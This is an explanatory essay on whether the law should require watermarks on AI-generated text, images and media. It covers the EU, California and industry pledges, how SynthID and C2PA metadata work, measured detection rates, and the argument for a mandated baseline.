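# Mandatory or voluntary watermarking of AI-generated content

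## What a provenance watermark is, and who could require it

A provenance watermark is a signal that the maker of a generative AI system builds into the text, images, audio or video the system produces, so that software can later recognise the content as AI-made. People normally cannot see or hear it. Provenance means information about where content came from and how it has changed, and a watermark is one of several ways to carry that information. Large AI companies publicly promised such marks in 2023. Since then, China, the European Union and California have each required some form of marking by law. People still disagree about whether the law should require marking or leave the choice to companies, and much of the disagreement is about what someone who later comes across the content can learn from a mark.

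*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviews 49 policy documents from the United States and the EU and finds that "watermarking" sometimes means hidden signals only, sometimes hidden signals and file tags together, and sometimes every method of tracing content. President Biden's executive order on AI defined it as embedding information "which is typically difficult to remove", which would exclude an ordinary file tag. The broader and safer term "machine-readable mark" means any signal in or attached to content that software can read as a sign of AI origin. It covers both watermarks and signed metadata, which behave quite differently once a file is shared.

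### One image, from prompt to feed

Suppose a travel agency asks ChatGPT for a photorealistic picture of a real beach and posts the result on Instagram. OpenAI is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market. The agency is the deployer because it uses the system in its professional work. Instagram is the platform because it distributes content that others made, and a person who sees the picture there is the viewer.

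OpenAI acts first, adding two marks to the image. One is a watermark from Google's SynthID family. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides a watermarking system into two stages: embedding, which alters the image imperceptibly, and verification, in which a detector extracts the signal and compares it with a reference or a secret key. The other mark is signed metadata, a record that travels with the file and carries a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press. C2PA calls these records Content Credentials. OpenAI says it uses both marks because metadata can hold more information, while a watermark is more likely to survive something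 like a screenshot.

The agency's designer may well take that screenshot, crop the picture or save it in another format. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images* lists platforms, editing tools and file conversions that can strip metadata. The watermark is in the pixels, so it is more likely to survive. In the EU, a picture that resembles a real place and would falsely appear authentic counts as a deepfake, and the agency, as the deployer, must itself disclose that the picture is artificial. The usual way is a visible label, a notice that a person can see or hear, and the EU has issued a set of icons for the purpose. Some providers add visible labels themselves. Snapchat, for example, puts a small ghost on the images its AI makes.

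The file then reaches Instagram, whose owner, Meta, dates its present labels to May 2024 in *Labeling AI Content* (2025). Meta shows the words "AI info" when it detects industry-standard indicators in an image or when the uploader discloses the use of AI. The metadata body IPTC quotes Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, as saying that the company was building tools to find the "AI generated" information in the C2PA and IPTC standards. A tool that reads only metadata will find nothing in a screenshot, even if the watermark is intact. Whether the viewer sees a label can therefore depend on which mark survived and which marks the platform looks for.

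Few viewers interact with AI labels. Over 29 days in October 2024, Meta counted more than 380 billion views of "AI info" labels on Facebook and more than 26 million actions, such as clicking to learn more, or about one action for every 15,000 views. A viewer who wants to check a picture can upload it to OpenAI's verification page, where a detector (a tool that checks content for a particular provider's mark) looks for OpenAI's signals. If it finds one, the picture very probably came from an OpenAI tool. If it finds none, the viewer learns little. OpenAI's *Content provenance* explains that someone may have stripped the metadata, the watermark may have degraded, the image may come from an older model, or another company's system may have made it. People may nonetheless take an unlabelled picture as genuine because other pictures carry labels, a tendency called implied authenticity.

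If ChatGPT wrote the caption under the beach and the text carries no mark, a suspicious reader may turn to an AI-text classifier, a program that guesses from the wording alone whether a machine wrote a passage. Fábrega and colleagues report that these classifiers are prone to high false-positive rates and that writers can easily evade them. A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly attributes to AI. For a watermark detector, the term means the share of unmarked items that it wrongly reports as marked. OpenAI offered such a classifier but later withdrew it.

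### Three arrangements

Under purely voluntary adoption, a company chooses whether to mark its output, and it may or may not pledge publicly to do so. It also decides which products and media to cover, and it can stop.

A mandate is a legal duty to mark AI-generated content, backed by penalties. Cao and colleagues classify China as having a mandate, and California now has one too, a statute covering images, video and audio. In the simplest kind of mandate, the legislature or regulator sets the terms, and there is no separate code for companies to sign.

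Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of systems that generate synthetic content to mark that content, with narrow exceptions. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice. Signing it makes compliance easier to prove, but the duty to mark applies whether or not a company signs. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance in every member state. Companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate, and the market surveillance authorities of different countries will judge them case by case.

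The European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) listed 266 organisations as signatories on 18 November 2026, 103 of them in the section for providers. Those 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The figure of 103 somewhat overstates how many companies the duty binds, because sellers of marking and detection tools may also sign that section.

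### From pledges to law

The voluntary arrangement had its first large trial in July 2023, when the White House obtained commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to develop "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for audio and visual content, and tools for checking whether an item came from their systems. The mark was to identify the service or model but did not have to identify the user.

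The watermarking promise excluded text, although some press reports at the time included it. It also excluded audiovisual content that people could readily tell from reality, systems that a company introduced before its watermark was ready, and any model no more powerful than those already on the market, a list that named GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, pointed out that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more firms joined in September, including Adobe, Nvidia and Stability, and the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures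 Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Two pledges followed in 2024, and both were looser on marking. Technology companies announced the first, the AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), at the Munich Security Conference. The signatories committed only to "working toward" machine-readable marks, where appropriate, on realistic images, audio and video that users make with their models. The commitments ran only through 2024 and excluded models meant for research or mainly for business customers. The signatories also conceded that no technique or combination of techniques could fully remove the risk. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reports that 20 companies signed at the start, and the number later reached 27.

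At the Seoul summit in May, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories from outside the United States included Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. One clause, in a list of existing best practices, covers marking. Under it, the signatories would develop and deploy ways for users to understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. The companies also promised to report publicly on how they carried out the numbered commitments, which concern severe risks. That promise does not cover the marking clause, which is not one of the numbered commitments.

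Legislators were busy in the same years, mostly without result. Fábrega and colleagues collected 43 bills and laws on AI transparency from the United States and the EU, dating from January 2022 to January 2025. Seven became law, and not all of the seven concern marks by providers; several deal with election advertising. The main dates, from the first pledge to the point at which the EU duty covered old and new systems alike, are these:

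- 21 July 2023: seven companies make the White House commitments. Eight more follow on 12 September.
- 16 February 2024: technology companies announce the election accord in Munich.
- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments.
- 1 August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force, with most of its duties, marking among them, to apply later.
- 10 June 2026: the EU's final code appears, with the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).
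- 27 July 2026: an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, enters into force, three days after the publication date that the law firm Cooley gives in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It grants older systems a short grace period.
- 1 August 2026: California's AI Transparency Act takes effect, according to the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). Duties for large platforms start in January 2027.
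- 2 August 2026: the EU marking duty begins to apply to systems that come onto the market from that day.
- 2 December 2026: the grace period ends and the duty reaches older systems too. A provider that fails to mark risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out.

### The dispute

Supporters of a mandate argue that the absence of a mark is informative only if nearly every generator applies one. Otherwise, an image with no detected mark could be either a real photograph or an unmarked fake. Supporters doubt that companies will reach that coverage voluntarily. Fábrega and colleagues think disclosures are unlikely to suit a provider's business interests, because providers may expect them to discourage use. In *AI*, the German broadcaster DW quoted a similar doubt about the 2023 pledges.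 The non-profit Common Sense Media said that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary promises. In September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies that had deployed imperceptible watermarks: Google, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI extended its marks to text in October 2026, but only in the EU, and *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gave compliance with the AI Act as the reason. Supporters want the law to set a minimum safeguard that every provider must meet, even if it is not sufficient alone. Open-weight models are difficult even for supporters, because anyone can download, run and modify the parameters and may be able to switch the marking off.

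Critics of a mandate expect demand and reputation to drive most watermarking. Publishers and advertisers want to know what they are buying, and a provider whose fakes make the news has a reason to help trace them. Google and OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee in the first half of 2024, long before any EU marking duty applied, and OpenAI's images carried both kinds of mark by May 2026. (The EU deadline was already set by then, so the timing is as consistent with preparation for the law as with goodwill.) Critics also object that a law would lock in immature technology. Louisiana's governor vetoed an AI transparency bill, citing free-speech concerns and the need for further study. On the day the EU duty reached older systems, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology), in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), reported that common EU standards for marking, and rules for making detectors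 work together, were still in draft. The AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but it prescribes no particular method. The code drafted under it can still fix details that the Act leaves open. In *The Watermarking Era*, Uuk (2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, defended text watermarks against the complaint that they spoil the writing. Bontcheva said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 150 words, after talks with large providers. A company that has built its system around that number has less reason to look for a method that works on shorter texts.

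## How marks are embedded and detected, and how often detection fails

A text watermark is a statistical pattern spread over many word choices, so detecting it requires a long enough passage. Whether 200 tokens are enough depends on how predictable the text is and how much someone edits it afterwards. Images can carry a much stronger signal, and signed metadata works differently from both. A single legal standard for all three would be too strict for text or too lenient for images.

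### How SynthID-Text marks a sentence

The best-documented text watermark is SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its chatbot Gemini. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which changes a single step in how a language model writes. Anthropic has since adopted a version for its Claude models (Anthropic, *How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026).

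A language model produces one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In Anthropic's example, the words "The weather today was cold and" are likely to be followed by "overcast" or "grey" and unlikely to be followed by "sugary". SynthID-Text replaces this random draw with a process that looks just as random to a reader but that the holder of a secret key can check later.

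Before each draw, the software computes a seed from the last four tokens and the provider's key. The seed looks random, but the same inputs always produce the same seed. A set of scoring functions then uses the seed to give every candidate token a series of scores, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Because the seed depends on the preceding words, "grey" might score 1, 0, 1 in one sentence and 0, 0, 1 in the next. Without the key, nobody can distinguish the scores from random 0s and 1s.

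The scores decide a knockout tournament between candidate tokens. In the three-round version that Dathathri and colleagues use as an illustration, the software draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher first score wins, and a coin toss breaks ties. The software then pairs the four winners and compares their second scores, and it compares the last two candidates on their third. The winner becomes the next token in the text, and the procedure starts again with a new seed.

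Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their tests. Running such a tournament literally would require drawing more than a billion candidates for every token, but an equivalent calculation over the whole vocabulary avoids this. On one small open model, the 30 rounds raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, an increase of 0.57%.

With two candidates in each match, the method favours no word overall. Across all possible seeds, "grey" comes up exactly as often as the model's probabilities dictate, because the scores are as likely to raise its chances as to lower them. Dathathri and colleagues call this setting non-distortionary. Matches with more than two candidates produce a stronger mark, but they shift the probabilities and reduce quality to some extent. Even with two candidates, the watermark makes several answers to the same prompt more alike. A repeated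 run of four tokens would also produce the same seed, which can make the text loop, so the software skips the watermark wherever a run recurs.

To check a text, a detector needs the key but not the language model. It recomputes the seed at each position from the four preceding tokens, looks up the scores of the token at that position, and averages the scores over the whole text. In unmarked text, zeros and ones are equally common, so the average is near one half. In marked text, the average is higher because the tournament favors tokens with high scores. The provider chooses a threshold, and the detector reports a mark if the average exceeds it. A lower threshold catches more marked text but also flags more unmarked text, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. Text marked under another company's key scores like unmarked text.

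### Why predictable text carries little signal

The tournament can favour high scores only where the candidates differ. In a single round with two candidates, if both are the same token, the winner scores 1 half the time, as any unmarked token would. If they are different tokens, the winner scores 0 only when both do, which happens one time in four, so it scores 1 three times in four.

Let C be the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws produce the same token. C equals the sum of the squared token probabilities. The winner then scores 1 with probability C/2 + 3(1 − C)/4 = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4. The excess over one half, (1 − C)/4, is the signal that one token contributes in the first round.

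When two words are equally likely, C is 0.5 and the signal is 0.125. If the model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, C rises to 0.82 and the signal drops to 0.045. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", another of Anthropic's examples, the model is nearly certain that "Mathematica" comes next, so the signal is almost zero. Further rounds add evidence, but each one reduces the remaining uncertainty, so later rounds add less.

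This explains why some kinds of writing hardly carry a mark. If Claude corrects only the grammar of a person's essay, only those few corrections can carry the watermark. A translation by Claude carries it throughout, because Claude supplies every word. Program code usually has to be exact, which leaves room for a watermark mainly in comments and arbitrary names. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choice further. If that tendency continues, detectors will need longer passages to recognise text from better models.

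### A worked example

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, provide formulas that turn the signal into a required length. They treat a simplified watermark with one tournament round. Let n be the number of tokens that the detector scores, and α the highest false-positive rate that the provider will accept. The detector reports a mark when the mean score exceeds

1/2 + √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

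For a false-positive rate of 1% and 200 tokens, ln(1/α) is about 4.605. Dividing this by 400 and taking the square root gives 0.107, and adding 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.607. If every token is an even choice between two words, C is 0.5, the signal is 0.125, and the expected score is 0.625, just above the threshold.

Suppose an editor who does not know the key replaces 10% of the tokens at random. Each replacement destroys the signal of the token it removes and changes the seed for the next four tokens. A position keeps its signal only if its own token and the four before it are all unchanged, which has probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The average signal falls from 0.125 to about 0.074 and the expected score to 0.574, well below the threshold. Longer texts have lower thresholds, and at roughly 420 tokens the threshold equals the expected score.

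At that length, the detector catches only about half of the marked texts, because chance puts some above their expected score and others below it. It needs considerably more text to catch 95% of them. The table applies the formulas to the even choice and to the more predictable case where one word has a 90% probability. The last column uses a conservative bound. Delbianco and colleagues also give a closer approximation, which roughly halves the number of tokens required.

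| Choice at each token | Tokens replaced | Signal per token | Tokens for the expected score to reach the threshold | Tokens sufficient to catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | none | 0.125 | about 150 | about 480 |
| 50% / 50% | 10% | 0.074 | about 420 | about 1,380 |
| 90% / 10% | none | 0.045 | about 1,140 | about 3,710 |
| 90% / 10% | 10% | 0.027 | about 3,260 | about 10,640 |

Gemini and Claude may well do better than this, because a watermark with many rounds provides more evidence per token. The ratios are more informative than the absolute lengths. Replacing one token in ten almost triples the length needed for detection, and going from an even choice between tokens to one where a single token has a 90% probability multiplies it by nearly eight.

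Delbianco and colleagues also simulated a detector that classified the evidence as supporting a mark, not supporting one, or inconclusive. At 200 tokens, with 10% of them replaced, the detector identified only 23.9% of the marked texts, and about two-thirds were inconclusive. At 3,200 tokens, it identified 89.9%. The simulation used a single round and artificial word probabilities, and it tested only simple substitutions, so insertions, paraphrases and translations would need separate tests.

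The simulation also exposed two ways for a provider to overrate its own detector. One is to set the thresholds on clean text only. When Delbianco and colleagues did that and then replaced 15% of the tokens, the detector missed between 80% and 99.8% of the marked texts, against about 10% when they had set the thresholds on similarly edited text. The other is to estimate the mark's tolerance by counting the tokens that survive editing. The detector cannot tell which tokens those are, so the damaged positions dilute the average. For texts of 4,000 tokens, a provider relying on this count would conclude that the mark tolerates the replacement of 36% of the tokens, when the true limit was 20%.

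### Detection and quality in real text

In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public implementation of SynthID-Text, in its non-distortionary setting, on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended questions, each model wrote a marked answer, an unmarked answer from the same random starting point, and a second unmarked answer from a different starting point. The last answer served as a control, since two ordinary runs of a model also differ. They repeated the procedure on 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

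Detection was much weaker than in the even-choice example. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found 39% of the unedited marked prose at 200 tokens on both models. At 400 tokens, it found 56% on one model and 59% on the other. The most likely reason is that one next word is usually much more probable than the others in such models, so an average token carries far less signal than an even choice would.

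The detector did little better than guessing on code. Nemecek and colleagues measured how well it separated watermarked from unwatermarked text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.78 and 0.82 on full-length prose, but 0.55 and 0.57 on code. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart. Most samples were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens.

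These figures come from the simplest detector, which averages the raw scores. Google also distributes a trained detector, and Dathathri and colleagues found that some other scoring rules improve detection. A company's own detector might therefore do better on its own model's text, but outsiders cannot check because providers have not disclosed their settings. The tests covered only English. Still, given these results, it is hard to argue that a detector will usually find the mark in a 200-token text, even if nobody has edited it.

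The watermark had little effect on the quality of prose, no more than generating the answer again. Nemecek and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how hard a text is for another language model to predict. The watermark changed perplexity by 0.3% on each model, while using a different random starting point changed it by 1.5% on Llama. In blind comparisons, an AI judge preferred the marked answers 50.1% and 51.5% of the time, where 50% means no preference.

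When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, users complained that marking would spoil generated code. The measurements give that complaint limited support. On Gemma, 61.8% of the marked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of the unmarked ones. On Llama, the pass rate fell from 63.8% without the mark to 60.7% with it. That 3.1-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and its uncertainty range extends slightly past the five-point limit that Nemecek and colleagues had set in advance for calling two results equivalent. Because the loss was small and appeared on only one of the two models, more models need testing before drawing a general conclusion.

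Google has run a far larger quality test on its own product, Gemini. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared users' ratings of about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller experiment, human raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. Their ratings showed no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

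The live test used real users and real questions, but thumbs ratings are crude, and few people would use one to report a slightly duller sentence. Nemecek and colleagues object that Google ran the test itself and published only aggregate results. Their own experiment, which involved no vendor, nonetheless supports Google's result for prose. Damage to the writing is therefore not a sound objection to marking long prose, at least in the non-distortionary setting. The stronger objection is how often the detector misses the mark.

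### Images: more room for a signal

A 512 by 512 image has more than 260,000 pixels, and people can't see small changes to the colour values of most of them. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google uses such changes to embed watermarks. By October 2025, Google's system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

The system uses two neural networks: an encoder that slightly changes the pixels of a finished image, and a decoder that estimates whether those changes are present. The developers train the two together, penalising missed marks and false alarms and limiting visible differences from the original. During training, they also alter images in everyday ways before the decoder sees them, so that the networks learn a pattern that survives these alterations. After training, they set the decision threshold to match a chosen false-positive rate.

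The watermark can also carry a payload, a short message that might identify the model that made the image. In the version Google offers to partners, the payload is 136 bits long. Invisibility, robustness and payload size trade off against one another. A more visible mark is easier to detect and can hold more data. Flat logos, black-and-white pictures and sparse drawings are the hardest images to mark because, like predictable text, they offer few places to hide a change.

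Some watermarks enter the image while the model is generating it. These can leave quality untouched, but each depends on a particular model. Google chose to mark finished images so that one system could cover all its present and future generators. Marking finished images makes a uniform duty easier to meet, since a provider can attach the same encoder to any model, but it also makes the watermark easy to turn off.

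Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs with 30 common transformations, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in the text experiments. The decoder detected the mark in every unaltered image, in 99.98% of images after transformations of random strength, and in 99.72% when each transformation was at full strength. After combinations of severe transformations, it detected 98.06%. The best of the seven other methods tested reached 90.62% at random strength and 83.37% at full strength. Human raters also noticed fewer flaws in images with Google's mark than in those with any rival's. Google chose the transformations and ran the comparison, which may favour its own product, but the choice of tests alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

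The transformations fall into groups such as colour, noise, overlays, image quality and geometry. AI editing differs from these because the editor redraws part or all of the picture. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) tested three watermarks that withstood compression and blurring. After one current editing model changed the pictures according to written instructions, 16.1% to 23.9% of the marks were still detectable in a set of bedroom images, 33.9% to 42.2% in church images, and 60.6% to 75.0% in a general set whose instructions included lighting changes and small additions. The result depended heavily on the tool, as a different editor left at least 95% of the marks intact.

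Detection also depends on the extent of the edit. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) reports that one watermark kept 94.7% of its detections after edits that cleaned up the background, but only 22.4% to 25.9% after edits that replaced the main subject, scene or action. The detector's threshold allowed a nominal false-positive rate of 20%, so the lower figures are barely above the rate expected for unmarked images.

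Such losses do less harm when the second AI system adds its own mark. A picture with a new main subject is largely that system's output, and the new mark still identifies it as AI-made. If the system adds no mark, the trace disappears. Near-perfect detection rates after cropping and compression are therefore not a reliable guide to detection on the internet, where people routinely pass pictures from one AI tool to another.

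### Signed metadata and why files lose it

A Content Credential under the C2PA standard is a signed record attached to a file, not a statistical pattern. When Claude creates a PNG or JPEG file, for example, the software attaches a record that Claude made or processed it. The software includes a hash of the content, a short string that changes if the content changes, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone with suitable software can use the matching public certificate to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since it was signed.

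If the check succeeds, the result is close to conclusive on those two points. A valid signature does not arise by chance, so there is no threshold to tune and no false-positive rate in the ordinary sense. The signature proves who made the statements in the record, but not that they are true. Public checking is also easy to offer. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a free tool for reading the company's file credentials, whereas its text detector remains in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. The difference comes largely from the secret key that a watermark detector normally needs. Nemecek and colleagues point out that researchers have designed watermarks anyone can verify with a public key, so closed detection is not technically necessary.

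Screenshots and file conversions can strip the record because it is stored alongside the image data, not in the pixels themselves. A program that converts or compresses an image decodes the file into pixels and writes them to a new file, and it copies the record only if its developers built it to do so. Even a copied record would be invalid after compression, because the content changes and the hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports C2PA avoids this problem by adding a new signed record that refers to the earlier one.

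Gowal and colleagues note that files often lose their metadata by accident. A credential stored in metadata works perfectly until one ordinary step in handling the file removes it completely, whereas a watermark weakens gradually. Text copied out of a chat window has no file to hold metadata.

Metadata and watermarks can support each other. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) explains that C2PA distinguishes a "hard binding", such as the hash, from a "soft binding", such as a watermark or a fingerprint, which can help re-establish where content came from after a conversion has removed the metadata. A fingerprint is a compact description of an image that the provider stores in a database and compares with later copies. Gowal and colleagues found that fingerprints tend to produce false matches, increasingly so as the database grows, whereas watermarks tend to produce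 misses. Using both offsets some of the errors of each. Combining watermarks with metadata can also create conflicts, because the two may no longer agree after an edit.

### Deliberate removal and forgery

The measurements so far cover ordinary handling. The guarantees are weaker against people who deliberately try to defeat a mark. Gowal and colleagues state that perfect security is impossible, and that Google therefore tries to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as it can.

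Delbianco and colleagues summarise a 2024 proof by Zhang and others that no watermark can be guaranteed to survive every efficient attacker while the content keeps its quality. The proof assumes that the attacker has certain capabilities, and it does not imply that every watermark in use is easy to remove. Under those assumptions, however, no watermark could satisfy a law that required it to be unremovable.

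Sadasivan and colleagues also derived a limit that applies to any detector. It depends on d, the total variation distance between machine text and human text, which runs from 0, when the two are statistically identical, to 1, when they never overlap. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no detector can score higher than 1/2 + d − d²/2. The maximum is 0.595 when d is 0.1 and 0.875 when d is 0.5. A watermark helps by making marked text more distinct from unmarked text, which raises d. Editing lowers d again, and the need to preserve quality limits how far the provider can raise it.

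People can also forge marks to make content appear to come from a system that never produced it. Cao and colleagues distinguish security, which means that only authorised parties can apply a mark, from robustness, which means that a genuine mark stays in place. A watermark could be robust without being secure. Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting an image as Google's only if it carries the right payload and matches a stored fingerprint, which makes forgery harder but requires the company to keep a database.

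Removal and forgery weaken a marking law in different ways. An item whose mark has been removed joins the large pool of content about which a detector provides no useful information. A forged mark is false evidence, and forgery becomes more tempting as courts, editors and platforms come to trust the marks. A detected mark should therefore count as strong but rebuttable evidence of origin.

### What a legal minimum can require of each medium

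In 2025 Souverain compared the main families of text watermark against the AI Act's four criteria (effective, interoperable, robust and reliable) and concluded that none yet met all four. One difficulty is that the criteria overlap. Souverain interprets "reliable" as detectable and "effective" as not reducing the quality of the output, and found no established way to measure interoperability. A workable minimum standard has to turn these criteria into tests that differ by medium.

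For images, the law can reasonably require both a watermark and signed metadata. It can also require the watermark to meet a minimum detection rate, at a stated false-positive rate, after a published list of ordinary transformations. Only Google's system exceeded 99% detection in Google's own comparison, so a minimum that high could leave smaller providers dependent on a competitor's technology. A lower minimum would admit more methods and still catch most images that people only crop or compress. AI editing tools should have to add a new watermark, since the old one may not survive editing.

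Audio and video can follow the same model, but there is less evidence for setting a numerical minimum. Gowal and colleagues expect their conclusions about deployment to extend to audio, but note that little research has been published on audio or video. Until there are more measurements, the law can require a mark and a documented test of it without setting a pass rate.

A law can reasonably require providers to watermark long prose, because doing so has almost no effect on quality. The evidence does not support requiring every marked text to be detectable at 200 tokens, the length from which the EU code asks signatories to apply a watermark. As Delbianco and colleagues write, "a duty to mark is not a warranty of detectability." Legislators can require providers to measure and publish detection rates by length, language and degree of editing, and to have their detectors return "inconclusive"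 when the evidence is weak. Such a rule would also protect people whose own writing a detector might wrongly flag.

A watermark requirement achieves very little for short messages and code. Providers could strengthen the signal by forcing less natural choices, but in code these may be errors, and Nemecek and colleagues cite earlier work in which a stronger kind of watermark, applied at every token, made programs fail more often. Signed metadata is a more sensible minimum where the system delivers a file in a format that supports it. A snippet pasted into another program will usually carry no usable mark, even if the law requires one.

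## The case for a mandated baseline: the comparison with product labels

The argument for making marks compulsory follows the one behind ingredient lists on food. It has five steps:

1. People who come across a picture, a recording or a text cannot tell for themselves whether AI made it.
2. Deception mostly harms people who are not the provider's customers, so the market will not protect them.
3. A mark informs people only if nearly all AI content carries one.
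4. Marking is cheap.
5. The law should therefore set a minimum that every provider must meet.

### What people can see for themselves

People are poor at spotting AI content. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British study in which participants had to pick the one deepfake out of five videos. They were right 21.6% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Deepfake tools have improved since then.

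People also mistake real content for fake. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many of those who saw the real photograph later believed it was synthetic. Thinking the picture was AI-made cut both demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality by about 10 percentage points, even when the photograph was authentic. Labels did little to correct the mistaken beliefs.

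So the first step of the argument holds, but it shows a need that marking AI content meets only indirectly. A newspaper that publishes a genuine photograph wants readers to believe the photograph is real, and marks on other people's AI images help only if readers can trust that unmarked pictures are real.

### Who bears the harm

People who buy breakfast cereal usually eat it, so they have a reason to want the label. When someone uses AI to make a fake, the provider's customer is the person making it, who may well prefer it unmarked, and the harm falls on others. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend the state's marking law, gives examples. In February 2024, fake nude pictures of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school. A multinational company lost $25.6 million in Hong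 Kong after a video call on which all the participants except the victim were fake, including the chief financial officer. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and it is a standard reason for regulating a product instead of leaving its safety to buyers and sellers.

A mark would not prevent all of this harm. A girl whose classmates share a fake nude of her suffers even if they all know it is AI-generated. Similarly, Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that manipulated clips reduced support for the politicians they targeted even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake.

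Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, measured how much a warning helps the person depicted. In one of their three experiments, participants watched a minute of secretly filmed footage in which a fictional official seemed to admit taking a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average was 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 when a notice beforehand had identified the video as a deepfake. In a control group, noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession, and the average was −0.29. The warning was far more explicit than most platform labels, yet it removed only a little over 60% of the video's effect. Each of these three groups had only 34 to 48 people, and Clark and Lewandowsky concede that participants may have treated the fake confession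 as part of the fictional story.

The externality is real, and a watermark reduces the part that depends on people being fooled. Laws against the act itself, such as bans on sexual deepfakes, have to deal with the rest.

### How much coverage a mark needs

A detected mark is informative however few companies use one, provided that the detector is reliable. Wide coverage matters for what people can infer from the absence of a mark. Let a be the share of AI-made images among all those a person sees, and c the share of the AI-made ones on which software still finds a mark. If the detector never flags a real photograph, the chance that an unmarked image is AI-made is

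a(1 − c) / (1 − ac).

Suppose that 30% of the images in a feed are AI-made. The chance then falls as coverage rises:

| AI images on which software finds a mark | Chance that an unmarked image is AI-made |
|---|---|
| none | 30% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

Coverage here also depends on what happens to the file after the provider marks it. If generators mark 95% of AI images, 80% of those marks survive until upload, and the platform can read 90% of the surviving marks, coverage (c) is only 68%, and an unmarked image still has a 12% chance of being AI-made. A duty on providers alone can raise only the first of these three rates.

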